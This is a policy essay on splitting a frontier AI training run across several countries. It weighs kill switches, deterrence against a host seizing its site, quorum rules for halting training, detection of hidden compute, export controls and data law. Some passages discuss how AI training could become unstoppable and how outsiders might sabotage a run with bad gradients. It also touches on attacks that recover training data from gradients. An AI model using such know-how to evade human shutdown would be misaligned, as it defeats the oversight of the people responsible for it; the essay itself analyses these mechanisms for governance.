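### What a kill switch would have to reach

The kill switches that Forethought proposes work only if a foreign leader's command reaches the site and triggers a device there. The host can cut the cables before a command arrives, then have guards keep foreign inspectors out while engineers disable or replace the device. Foreign leaders could stop the site if they acted before the host cut the cables, but they might have only minutes to decide.

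The parties could instead use chips that run only while they receive regular permission from abroad. Cutting the cables would then stop the site, but so would an accidental break. The host would also have to accept that foreign governments could disable expensive hardware on its soil by not renewing permission. Engineers with the machines and no deadline may eventually find a way around the restriction. It is therefore best thought of as a delay, and the parties could estimate the length of that delay only by paying skilled engineers to attack the same hardware before the run.

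If the switch cuts off power or cooling, the host can repair the building or move the chips. Brookings points out that chips such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to smuggle. A switch that permanently disabled the chips would be harder to undo, but a hacker or a mistaken order could trigger it while all the partners were cooperating.

If a switch kept A's chips idle for 30 days, B, C and D would finish 30 days ahead of A instead of tying with it. But the switch would affect only the chips at the site. If A's host had other computing power equal to that of the whole run, losing the site would delay the host by only 13 days, from 27 to 40. With eight times that much, the delay would be about seven hours. If the host is the United States, site A has only about 0.14 percent of the country's AI computing power, based on the Stanford HAI and Epoch AI estimates.

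The switches would cover more of the relevant chips under Forethought's proposal, because members would ban frontier training outside the project and fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A government could still requisition chips that companies were using to run existing models, unless those chips also had switches. A switch at a site could not erase weights that the host had already copied elsewhere.

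### The deterrence argument, premise by premise

If the others can't reliably stop a host after a seizure, they might still deter it beforehand. The argument, which closely follows the one made for atomic plants in 1946, has four premises:

1. The others will notice the seizure.
2. The host will gain little from it at first.
3. The others will have time to respond before the host gains much more.
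4. They will be willing to bear the cost of responding, and the host knows it.

The first premise is true of soldiers and decrees, but not of secret copying.

The second premise depends on what the host can take. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that learning the theory behind American atomic weapons might save a rival a year or so, or no significant time at all, and that producing the weapons would still take many years. Weights are far more useful to a rival than theory because they are the product of the expensive work. In a full-copy split, the host therefore gains little only if it seizes the site early, or if it needs the finished model and has few chips. A layer split supports the premise much better, at least until someone assembles the complete model.

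The third premise can be written as an inequality:

days until the host has what it wants > days to notice + days to decide + days for the response to take effect

A large host may finish before the others have agreed on a response. If it trains a secret copy, their response may come too late however quickly they decide. A small host gains less from secrecy. If D's host has no other chips, it can't train its copy while D is busy with the joint run, although it might find a use for the unfinished model. In a layer split, a host that has made a secret copy still faces most of the delay.

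The fourth premise is the hardest to assess in advance. Each government might hope the others will impose the costly sanctions. A's host could also offer B's host a share of the finished model for staying out of the dispute. Once A's host has finished the run, punishing it will not take the model away, so the others may decide that good relations with it are worth more than punishing it.

### Nexperia, a company split between two governments

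A 2025 dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia tested some of these premises. Nexperia belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech and makes simple chips for cars and household appliances. It made wafers, which are discs of unfinished chips, in Germany and Britain and sent most of them to China for assembly and testing. About 70 percent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). As in a layer split, no single country had the whole process.

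On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economics minister used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. His order let him block or reverse decisions at the company Nexperia while production continued (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The state did not become the owner. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), Nexperia's chief executive had been improperly transferring assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. A week after the order, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights in Nexperia under an independent administrator, in a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board.

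China stopped exports from Dongguan on 4 October, according to Bruegel's *The Nexperia crisis* (2025). This was four days after the order, which the Dutch government had not yet announced. Nexperia met about 40 percent of the European car industry's needs for such chips, so the effects spread quickly. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, blamed the Dutch side for the disruption. On 1 November it said it would exempt some exports, as DW reported, and on 9 November it lifted the ban after 36 days. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it, and described China's steps as "a show of goodwill".

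The company did not recover as quickly. In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the head office said that its Chinese units had taken their corporate seals and were ignoring instructions, directing customers' payments to unauthorized bank accounts and refusing to pay for wafers. The head office stopped supplying them with wafers in the usual way and began selling some directly to customers.

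Both sides lost a great deal, and so did companies outside the dispute:

- Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its revenue barely changed, at $2.04 billion, and it made about $414 million in operating income before those losses.
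- Wingtech had a net loss of 8.7 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2025, mainly because it had to reduce the recorded value of Nexperia, according to The Standard's *Nexperia says it is not trying to harm Wingtech shareholders* (2026).
- Honda expected the chip shortage to cost it 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, and stopped production at a Mexican plant, according to World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*. SemiMedia adds that Honda expected to sell about 110,000 fewer vehicles in North America.

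Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) also blames the dispute for a 93 percent fall in Wingtech's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The dispute seems to explain only part of the fall, because revenue fell by about 28 billion yuan and nine months of Nexperia's sales come to only about 10 billion.

By late 2026, the two halves were still separate. The Chinese half had found local manufacturers for its wafers, which began trial production in July and August, and it expected a fully domestic supply chain for its three main product lines by the end of the year. The Dutch half was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. In November its interim chief executive said that the two could still reunite, but also that his side had gained customers who wanted a supply independent of China (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could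 still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

The lawsuits have also grown. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of its control. Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a competing supply chain, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (2026). On 11 November, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech will appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. A Chinese court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets, but Nexperia (2026) said this did not affect its daily operations. Parties to a split run should expect similar trouble enforcing court orders against a host on its own territory.

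### What Nexperia says about deterrence

China retaliated against the Dutch order within days by banning exports, even though the ban hurt a Chinese-owned company. But the prospect of retaliation had not stopped the Dutch government, which may not have expected an export ban or may have thought that losing the technology would be worse.

The retaliation worked only partly. The minister suspended his order under what Bruegel calls enormous pressure from China, but Wingtech did not regain control, because the court's measures remained in force. The effect of China's export ban is also hard to isolate. The day before the Dutch order, the United States had extended its export restrictions on Wingtech to companies that Wingtech controlled, including Nexperia. The United States suspended that rule for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, and China agreed to allow chip exports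 again as part of the same easing of tensions.

If pressure takes roughly 50 days to change a government's decision, it would work in time against D's host, which would need 400 days to finish the run alone, but barely in time against A's host, which would need 80. If A's host also had other computing power equal to that of the whole run, it would finish in 27 days, long before the pressure worked.

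The comparison with Nexperia fails in an important way for full-copy splits, because governments can copy weights but not factories such as the Dongguan plant. A host with a full copy has nothing to replace, whereas each half of Nexperia had to replace the other's work with new suppliers and equipment, and the Chinese half took about nine months to reach even trial production. A layer split is much closer to Nexperia's situation, but a host with eight times the run's computing power could train a whole new model in 12 days, far faster than anyone can build a factory.

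Outside pressure to settle would probably also be weaker than in the Nexperia dispute. Nexperia ships more than 110 billion products a year, and carmakers had to stop production when deliveries failed. An unfinished model has no customers, so stopping a run would waste money and time but wouldn't halt production at other companies, and the governments could therefore let the dispute continue for much longer.

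### When a host wants nobody to have the model

Threatening to stop a run deters only a host that wants the run to finish. A government that mainly wants to keep the model from others may be content for the run to stop for everyone, for instance because its own national project would then be ahead.

A host that joined in good faith could also come to prefer this. Suppose D's host values a shared model at 10 and no model at 0, but expects a loss of 40 if A's host takes the model for itself. If p is the chance of that happening, continuing is worth

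10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

This is negative when p is above 20 percent, so D's host would rather stop the run, even though it thinks the partners will probably share the model as agreed.

If the model's layers are split across sites without backups, the host that seized site D could stop the run alone, and it would have little to fear if the other countries threatened to stop the run too. Full copies, or encrypted backups that the other three governments agreed to unlock, would let those countries finish the run without that host.

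The same preference can make deterrence more credible when a host wants the model for itself. If A's host seized its site in a layer split, B, C and D might rather have no model than let A's host have the only one. They would then refuse to supply their layers even if that ended the run, so A's host would have good reason to believe their threat to refuse. But the threat would deter it only if it lacked the chips to train its own model.

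## Reconciling resistance to seizure with the ability to stop training

A run that can continue after one government seizes its site can also continue after one government tries to stop it for a good reason. Suppose that on day 60 of the example run, researchers in D's country find that the unfinished model can help design biological weapons. Their government switches off site D and asks the others to stop too. In a full-copy split, the others can ignore the request and finish the model 44 days later.

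Kryś and colleagues call the ability to halt the training or use of a dangerous model "shutdownability". They argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't remove this ability entirely, because running the model on a large scale still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres that a government can reach. But a network without a coordinator might train or run a model with no obvious place for a government to intervene.

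The phrase "no-off problem" comes from *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), in which Alexander Long of Pluralis proposes networks whose members supply chips in return for part-ownership of the model. Such a model keeps running as long as enough computers stay online to hold all of it, so stopping it would require its members to leave at around the same time. Each would lose income by leaving, and a profitable model would attract replacements. Long considers this difficulty the most significant long-term risk of such networks.

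He also suggests that outsiders could stop a run in an emergency by repeatedly joining it and sending bad gradients until training fails. This works only if the network spot-checks its members' work. If it could check everything with little compute, physically disrupting the communication lines might be the only option left. A government in a split run could also send bad gradients from its own site, but the checks that protect the run from sabotage would also block a well-meant attempt to stop it.

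Someone has to notice the danger before anyone can order a stop. Long and colleagues' secret transforms make a model harder to inspect or disable, so they suggest that a varied group of participants monitor its behaviour and log the results for outside review. Whenever a model's layers are split between countries, a government could delay safety tests by withholding the layers it holds.

### How many countries can assemble the model or halt the run

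A simple model shows how the two goals conflict. Cut the AI model into S parts and keep each part in R countries, with one part per country, so that S × R countries take part. Assembling the complete model takes at least S countries. Halting the run takes at least R, because every country that holds a particular part has to withdraw. Four countries have three choices:

| Arrangement (S, R) | Fewest countries that can assemble the model | Fewest that can halt the run |
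|---|---|---|
| Full copies (1, 4) | 1 | 4 |
| Two halves, each in two countries (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Layer split without backups (4, 1) | 4 | 1 |

These are minimums. In the (2, 2) arrangement, two countries holding the same half can halt the run but not assemble the model, while two holding different halves can assemble the model but not halt the run.

Preventing a host from finishing the run alone is compatible with making it easy to stop. For a given number of countries, cutting the model into more parts leaves fewer copies of each, so fewer governments need to agree to halt the run. But keeping the run going when a host tries to block it conflicts with easy stopping, because a government that withdraws out of alarm has the same physical effect as one that withdraws to blackmail its partners. A design that prevents any single country from blocking the run therefore also prevents any single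 country from stopping it for safety.

The parties can improve on (2, 2) by letting the countries' holdings overlap. They could cut the model into six parts and give each part to a different pair of the four countries. Each country still holds half the model, but any two countries lack the part held only by the other two, so assembling the model takes three countries. Any two can halt the run.

Encrypted backups of a layer split give the same numbers if all three remaining governments must agree to unlock a missing site's layers. This seems a good compromise for four countries, because one worried government can pause the run and force the others to respond, but it needs a second government to join it to stop the run permanently.

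### Who may call a stop

The parties also need a rule for when they will all stop voluntarily. In a full-copy split, this rule depends on their cooperation, because the sites that want to continue can change the quorum setting in the software.

Suppose five countries host a harmless run, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of calling for a stop because of a false alarm, a change of government or an attempt to extract concessions. If any one country can stop the run, the chance that it ends early is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. If three must agree, the chance is about 0.1 percent.

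The three-country rule looks worse when the danger is real. Suppose each country then has a 60 percent chance of recognising it and calling a stop:

| Countries needed to stop | Harmless run halted | Dangerous run halted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 99% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 68% |

Requiring two countries instead of one to stop a run prevents nine tenths of the mistaken stops and still catches most of the dangerous runs. Requiring a majority prevents few additional mistaken stops and misses almost a third of the dangerous runs. These figures assume that governments decide independently, but governments that share intelligence do not. If all five always reacted alike, every rule would halt 5 percent of harmless runs and 60 percent of dangerous ones.

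The power to stop a run is also valuable in itself. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a "start switch" that would require cryptographic signatures from several parties, and warns that each party with a veto would gain enormous power.

Chips that need regular permission to run could also provide a stop rule, because training ends unless the parties renew permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget of operations, after which its user needs a new licence. In the example run, a licence for a tenth of the work would cover 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations across all the sites and last ten days. A host that seized a site just after a renewal would have only ten days of training left, unless it could defeat the chips' protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points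 out that licences can arrive by any channel, so an honest site that lost its connection could still continue.

The main drawback is that the run could stop by accident. Ten-day licences require nine renewals during the run, which makes 45 signatures if all five countries must sign each time. If each signature has a 0.5 percent chance of arriving too late, the run has a 20 percent chance of stopping by accident. If any three signatures are enough, the chance falls to about one in 90,000, but three governments then have to refuse to sign in order to stop the run deliberately. Shorter licences make accidents more likely, while longer ones let the run continue longer after governments decide to end it.

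*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with different rules for starting and stopping training. The treaty would ban the example run, which exceeds its limit of 10²⁴ operations for new training. For permitted runs above 10²² operations, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve in writing before training starts. Once a run has started, the treaty's technical body can order a pause by itself if it sees worrying capabilities, and the run stays paused until that body considers it safe.

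The head of the technical body can impose emergency changes to the draft's limits at once, but they lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves them, and any Council member can veto them. One country can therefore remove a restriction on training. Under an expiring licence that needs every signature, one country could instead stop training by refusing to sign. Parties to a split run should decide explicitly what happens when they disagree, because the default will favour either those who want to continue training or those who want to stop.

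The host countries could require fewer signatures to pause the run than to end it. Suppose each of the five countries can call one ten-day pause, and any three together can end the run. If each has a 5 percent chance of using its pause, the expected delay is 2.5 days and the longest possible delay is 50. That is much less harmful than the 23 percent chance of losing the whole run if any one country could end it and each had a 5 percent chance of doing so.

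But a pause could help a dishonest host in a full-copy split. A host with eight times the run's computing power elsewhere could call a pause on day 60 and secretly finish the remaining 40 days of work in five. In a layer split, the host would have only its own layers to work with.

Some of these rules need chips that don't yet exist. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure and an added processor that would enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Scher and colleagues think mechanisms able to withstand capable governments are two to five years away. A split run that started sooner would have to rely mostly on inspectors and power switches.

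### Why inspectors can stop a few large sites but not thousands of small ones

Stopping a registered site is technically simple. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the site's chips are all in one place, so the operator can cut their power from a single point. This works even if inspectors can't tell what the chips have been calculating. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors stay to confirm that the chips remain off, and would limit the number of sites to what inspectors can monitor. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats powering off as a last resort because it also prevents people from using the chips to run existing models. That loss is small at a site built only for one training run.

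An agreement to split a run is also one of the easier ones to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can already verify agreements to pool AI resources, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information. Verifying rules for all data-centre computing would take a few years of serious effort. The parties could therefore confirm that their four sites had stopped training, but it would be some years before they could also confirm that no party was continuing elsewhere.

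How hard it is to find an undeclared site depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A data centre of that size can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers, which are rare on such small buildings. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 100-kilowatt one fits in a shipping container.

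In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that identified data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. The 10-megawatt limit comes from that test alone, and intelligence agencies may do better. With that limit, only site A, at 12 megawatts, would be reliably visible from space. B and C would use less than 5 megawatts each and D about 2.4, so the other parties would have to know about them from the agreement. Deliberate concealment would make sites even harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites even ten times larger than the limit.

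*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) calculates how much training someone could do using sites far too small to detect. In its most ambitious case, 4,706 sites with 16 H100 chips each perform 10²⁶ operations over about two years, using ordinary internet connections. The hardware costs $3.8 billion. The method is inefficient, so one well-designed data centre could train a model about as good with a fifth of the computation. Rahman also has to extrapolate far beyond the largest experiments.

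Each pair of sites in this case holds one copy of the model, so S is 2 and R is 2,353. To halt the run, the authorities would have to close at least 2,353 sites. Closing a hundred would slow it by only a few percent. Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time instead of one by one. He expects monitoring internet traffic to help little, since each site could send and receive less data than many households do. A register of chips and rewards for whistleblowers look more promising, because thousands of sites need many chips and many staff. But he rates whistleblower programmes as weak against governments, the actors that matter in a split run.

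A split among four registered sites doesn't itself create an unstoppable run, but the governments would be improving methods for training over long distances, which could make one easier for others. Barnett lists advances in those methods among the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, and Scher and colleagues would restrict such research. Google and several startups already publish it, so the additional harm from a joint project may be small. The parties could reduce that harm by using dedicated fibre and ordinary training methods where distances allow.

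Stopping the chips does not delete the model's weights. Barnett calls verifying their deletion an unsolved problem, because ordinary training creates many copies of a model on different machines. A stop is therefore much more thorough when the model's layers are split across countries, because no government is left with a complete model that it could secretly continue training.

### An unstoppable run or one government's veto

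Barnett and Scher and colleagues mainly fear that governments will be unable to stop in time. They think advanced AI could cause human extinction. A finished model can run on only a few chips, so stopping after the model is dangerous may be too late. People who share this view, if they accept the run at all, should prefer an arrangement that lets any country halt it.

Long's fear is that a few companies and states will control AI. He expects smaller countries to become consumers of foreign models, with little influence over how the models behave, even when schools use them to teach. Governments in the countries that develop the models can regulate them for everyone, although most users live elsewhere and never chose those governments. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power, but they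 take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian control, but they think the present course carries more.

A more sceptical view is that governments can't keep this control anyway. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over all such infrastructure. The paper also warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. This is a serious objection to policing chips worldwide, but a weaker one to stopping a run at four sites whose locations every party knows.

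The disagreement is largely about which mistake is harder to reverse. If the parties wrongly stop the example run, they lose some months and the cost of 24 megawatts of computing, but they can resume from a checkpoint. They may also fall behind a rival outside the agreement, which could matter a great deal in a close race. If they wrongly continue, they may create a model that nobody can reliably delete. This difference favours making new training easy to stop, unless a dangerous rival is close behind.

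The case for letting one country stop the system alone weakens once people depend on the finished model. If hospitals and companies in four countries use it every day, a government that stops it by mistake causes immediate harm, and one that threatens to stop it can put strong pressure on the others. The parties could therefore let one country pause training but require several to agree before suspending the model's use. They would have to build that difference into the system, because in a layer split without backups, every answer needs all four sites, so any one country can cut off everyone's access.

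## Obtaining permission to move weights and data across borders

A full-copy split sends weights abroad but can keep training data at home, so its main legal obstacle is export controls. A layer split leaves the weights where they are but passes text, or activations calculated from it, through every country, which makes data law the main obstacle.

Any permission the parties get has to cover a continuous flow of transfers, because no licensing office could examine each one. With Decoupled DiLoCo, each site in the example run sends one fragment of the model every 26 seconds, or 333,000 fragments in 100 days.

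### Which transfers count as exports

Export law covers technology as well as goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that, under these regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

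No regulator seems to have ruled on the traffic between sites in a split run, so the table is an estimate based on how American rules treat similar transfers.

| Transfer in the example run | What the recipient gets | Is it an export of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint (12 terabytes) | The model and everything needed to resume training | Yes, if anything is |
| Complete 4-bit update (0.5 terabytes) | The latest version, if it has the previous one | Very probably |
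| One fragment (21 gigabytes) | A twenty-fourth of an update | Doubtful alone, very probably as a series |
| Activations | Intermediate results for particular pieces of text | Probably not |
| Encrypted backup without the key | Nothing readable | No, under certain conditions |
| Foreign engineer opens the weights at site A | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| Foreign engineer only sends prompts | Answers | Disputed |

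Updates are hard to separate from weights. Training starts from random numbers, which every site can generate from the same short seed, and each new version of the model is the old version plus an update. A site could therefore send only updates for 100 days, and its partners would still end up with the whole model. A government that controlled weights but not updates could not stop the model from crossing its border, so the parties should assume that a licence for either covers both.

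Activations are more like the output of an online service, and Harvard Law Review notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. But a partner that recorded enough of the inputs and outputs of A's layers could train a substitute for them. A regulator could cite this risk as a reason to control activations.

Unusually, US rules don't treat sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if it has approved end-to-end encryption and nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. But handing over the key needs the same permission as handing over the technology. The encrypted backups of a layer split could therefore probably go abroad without permission, but the rules don't clearly cover a key divided into parts that are useless on their own.

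### American controls on weights

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule of January 2025, which is no longer in force, would have settled most of these questions for the United States. It created a control category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporting them to most of the world would have required a licence, with an exception for companies from close allies. Models with published weights were exempt.

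The example run uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would have crossed the limit on day 84. Partners outside the exception could have exchanged updates without a licence until then, but would have needed one for the last 17 days.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It promised a replacement, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities ranging from a stricter worldwide licensing system to deals with individual countries. A new rule on chips followed in November 2026, but no American rule in force that December seems to list model weights as such. By default, a company can probably send them to an allied country without a licence.

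The government can change that default overnight. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, including Americans. The models came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

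The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for something. Harvard Law Review finds the legal basis weak. The letter cited a provision about military intelligence in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to all foreigners. Also, someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, so it is hard to argue that Anthropic "released" the model to them. A company sued on similar grounds on 23 June.

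A split run would have a weaker defence, because its sites do exchange weights. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology. A similar letter to the operator of site A could stop its updates to B, C and D and bar every foreign engineer from the weights on the same day, without any official having to enter the building. A licence requirement is therefore the easiest way for a host state to interrupt a run it has not seized.

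The parties would also struggle to predict such a letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June decision arbitrary. It says that a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted the decision, and that no agreed threshold existed. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, an executive order issued the same month says that it doesn't authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. But Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed its "voluntary framework" for frontier models in early August and declined to publish it. The designers of a split run therefore can't comply with its conditions in advance.

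### Chips for the likely hosts

The sites need chips before any weights can move. Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls on chips stay relevant under distributed training, because low-communication methods change how developers connect chips without reducing how many they need.

BIS changed these controls on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for five countries, which BIS justified by the risk that buyers there pass chips on to China. The rule also restored earlier requirements for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

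| Possible host | Does an advanced American AI chip need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Britain, Canada, Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Generally not |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the user or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Yes |
| China | Yes |

Because of the exception for American companies, a site in Singapore can get chips most easily if an American company runs it, subject to reporting. But if site A is in the United States, the US government can then give orders to the operators of both sites. An international organisation that owned the Singapore site would be more independent, but it would need a licence.

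The same rule makes it hard to include China in a run that uses American chips, even if all the chips stay outside China. A data centre now needs a licence for such chips if it provides "significant" computing power to or for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives a threshold of 12 million TPP for some of this access. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold, and even site D has the equivalent of about 3,500.

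Whether a joint run provides computing power "to or for" each of its members is open to interpretation. If a Chinese company owned part of the model, BIS could easily decide that it does.

### China's draft controls

China has gone further than the United States in specifying which models it would control. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export catalogue, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that the catalogue has two lists. Nobody may export technologies on the prohibited list, and exporting those on the restricted list requires a licence. Companies can export everything else after registering the contract.

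The thresholds appear in 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from a Chinese news magazine. The core technology of a model would be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

The example model has only half of the 2 trillion parameters, but it would still be restricted because it uses enough computation. Like the abandoned American rule, this one would leave the parties to work out whether the model becomes restricted on day 84 or is restricted from the start because it will eventually qualify.

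A smaller model can also fall under export controls because of the data it was trained on. China would ban exports of models trained on its "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese law and covers data that bears on national security or the foundations of the economy. If officials treated updates as part of the model, no licence would allow a Chinese site that trained on core data to send its updates abroad.

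The controls on clusters cover the technology that a split run itself uses. 荣 lists fast connections between chips, fault tolerance in distributed training, communication scheduling, and combining different kinds of chip, all for clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators. The example run has about 9,000 GB200-generation chips in total. It would need several times as many if it used weaker Chinese chips, and officials would then have to decide whether four sites in four countries count as one cluster.

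The exemptions are broad. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), access through websites, apps and programming interfaces doesn't count as an export, and the controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Most of the training methods that a split run would use are public in this sense, but the weights of an unfinished model aren't.

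The provision for joint research is probably the most useful one for a split run. China's commerce ministry told Xinhua that restricted technology would get automatic licences, issued almost on application, when Chinese companies do joint research with foreign resources, release AI technology as open source or run their own computing centres abroad (谢 and 黄 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Deploying a restricted model abroad still counts as an export, but it gets an automatic licence if the model runs on the company's own cloud. A jointly owned training run could plausibly qualify as joint research, but the parties would want written confirmation, because the ministry's examples all describe Chinese companies that keep control of what they send.

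Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters have to register, as ChinaTalk noted in October 2026 in *MOFCOM’s New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) requires this for three kinds of transaction: selling a listed technology to a foreign party, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign party own or control it. The ministry can add others by notice. Exporters must give the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The requirement also covers exports begun but not completed by 16 October, so a developer with a run in progress that day would have had to register midway.

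Registration seems quick for companies the government favours. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed it within a week, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster that ChinaTechNews quotes.

Moving the technology abroad before asking permission is a poor way to avoid the rules. According to 荣, the developer of the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025, then agreed to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August.

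### Data that has to stay at home

Brookings points out that even close allies may require companies to keep some data in the country. These rules differ in what they protect and from whom.

The European Union mainly restricts the transfer of personal data. Under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may send such data to a country whose protection the European Commission has found adequate, such as Japan, South Korea or Britain. To send it to other countries, the company usually needs approved contract terms and must check that local law allows the recipient to follow them. European regulators also count remote access from outside the EU as a transfer, so if an engineer there opens a training log containing Europeans' messages, the data has been exported even if the file stays in the EU. EU law generally forbids member states from requiring local storage of non-personal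 data, except for public security.

China's rules on data transfers protect the state's interests as well as people's privacy. Operators of critical infrastructure must store personal and important data in China. Anyone who wants to send important data abroad, or personal data on more than a million people, first needs a security assessment by the internet regulator. Smaller transfers of personal data can often use a standard contract.

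Other likely hosts have narrower rules. The United Arab Emirates bars health providers from storing or sending patients' data abroad, with some exceptions. Since April 2025, the United States has restricted access by China, Russia and four other countries to bulk sensitive data on Americans, such as health records of more than 10,000 people.

A full-copy split seems at first to fit these laws well, because D's share of the training data, about 8 terabytes of text, can stay in D's country. That share could include hospital records or government archives that the country would never give to the others. Kryś and colleagues think this could help countries cooperate on AI while each keeps control of its data.

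In a layer split, the other countries have to send their text to A and D. B and C receive only activations, but these protect the text poorly. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the exact input text from a model's internal activations. Their method needs the weights of the preceding layers, which B's host doesn't have, but the host could train a program to recover text from activations if it knew some of the texts that had passed through. Countries that want to contribute protected data should therefore avoid a layer split, or accept that this data will leave the country.

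### What updates reveal about the data

The objection to full copies is that updates are calculated from the data, and others can sometimes reverse the calculation to recover it. The volume of updates wouldn't prevent this, since D would send about 7 petabytes over the run, nearly 900 times the size of its text.

The reversal works because of how a layer's gradient arises. Suppose X is a table with one row of d numbers for each token that enters the layer, and E says how the layer's outputs should change for each token. The gradient for the layer's weights is

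G = XᵀE

Every column of G is a mixture of the rows of X. If there are fewer tokens than d, these mixtures fill only a small part of the space of possible lists of numbers. An attacker can test whether each vocabulary word's list lies in that part, which is true of the words in the batch and almost no others.

In *DAGER*, Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024) used this principle in an attack that recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from the gradients of language models.

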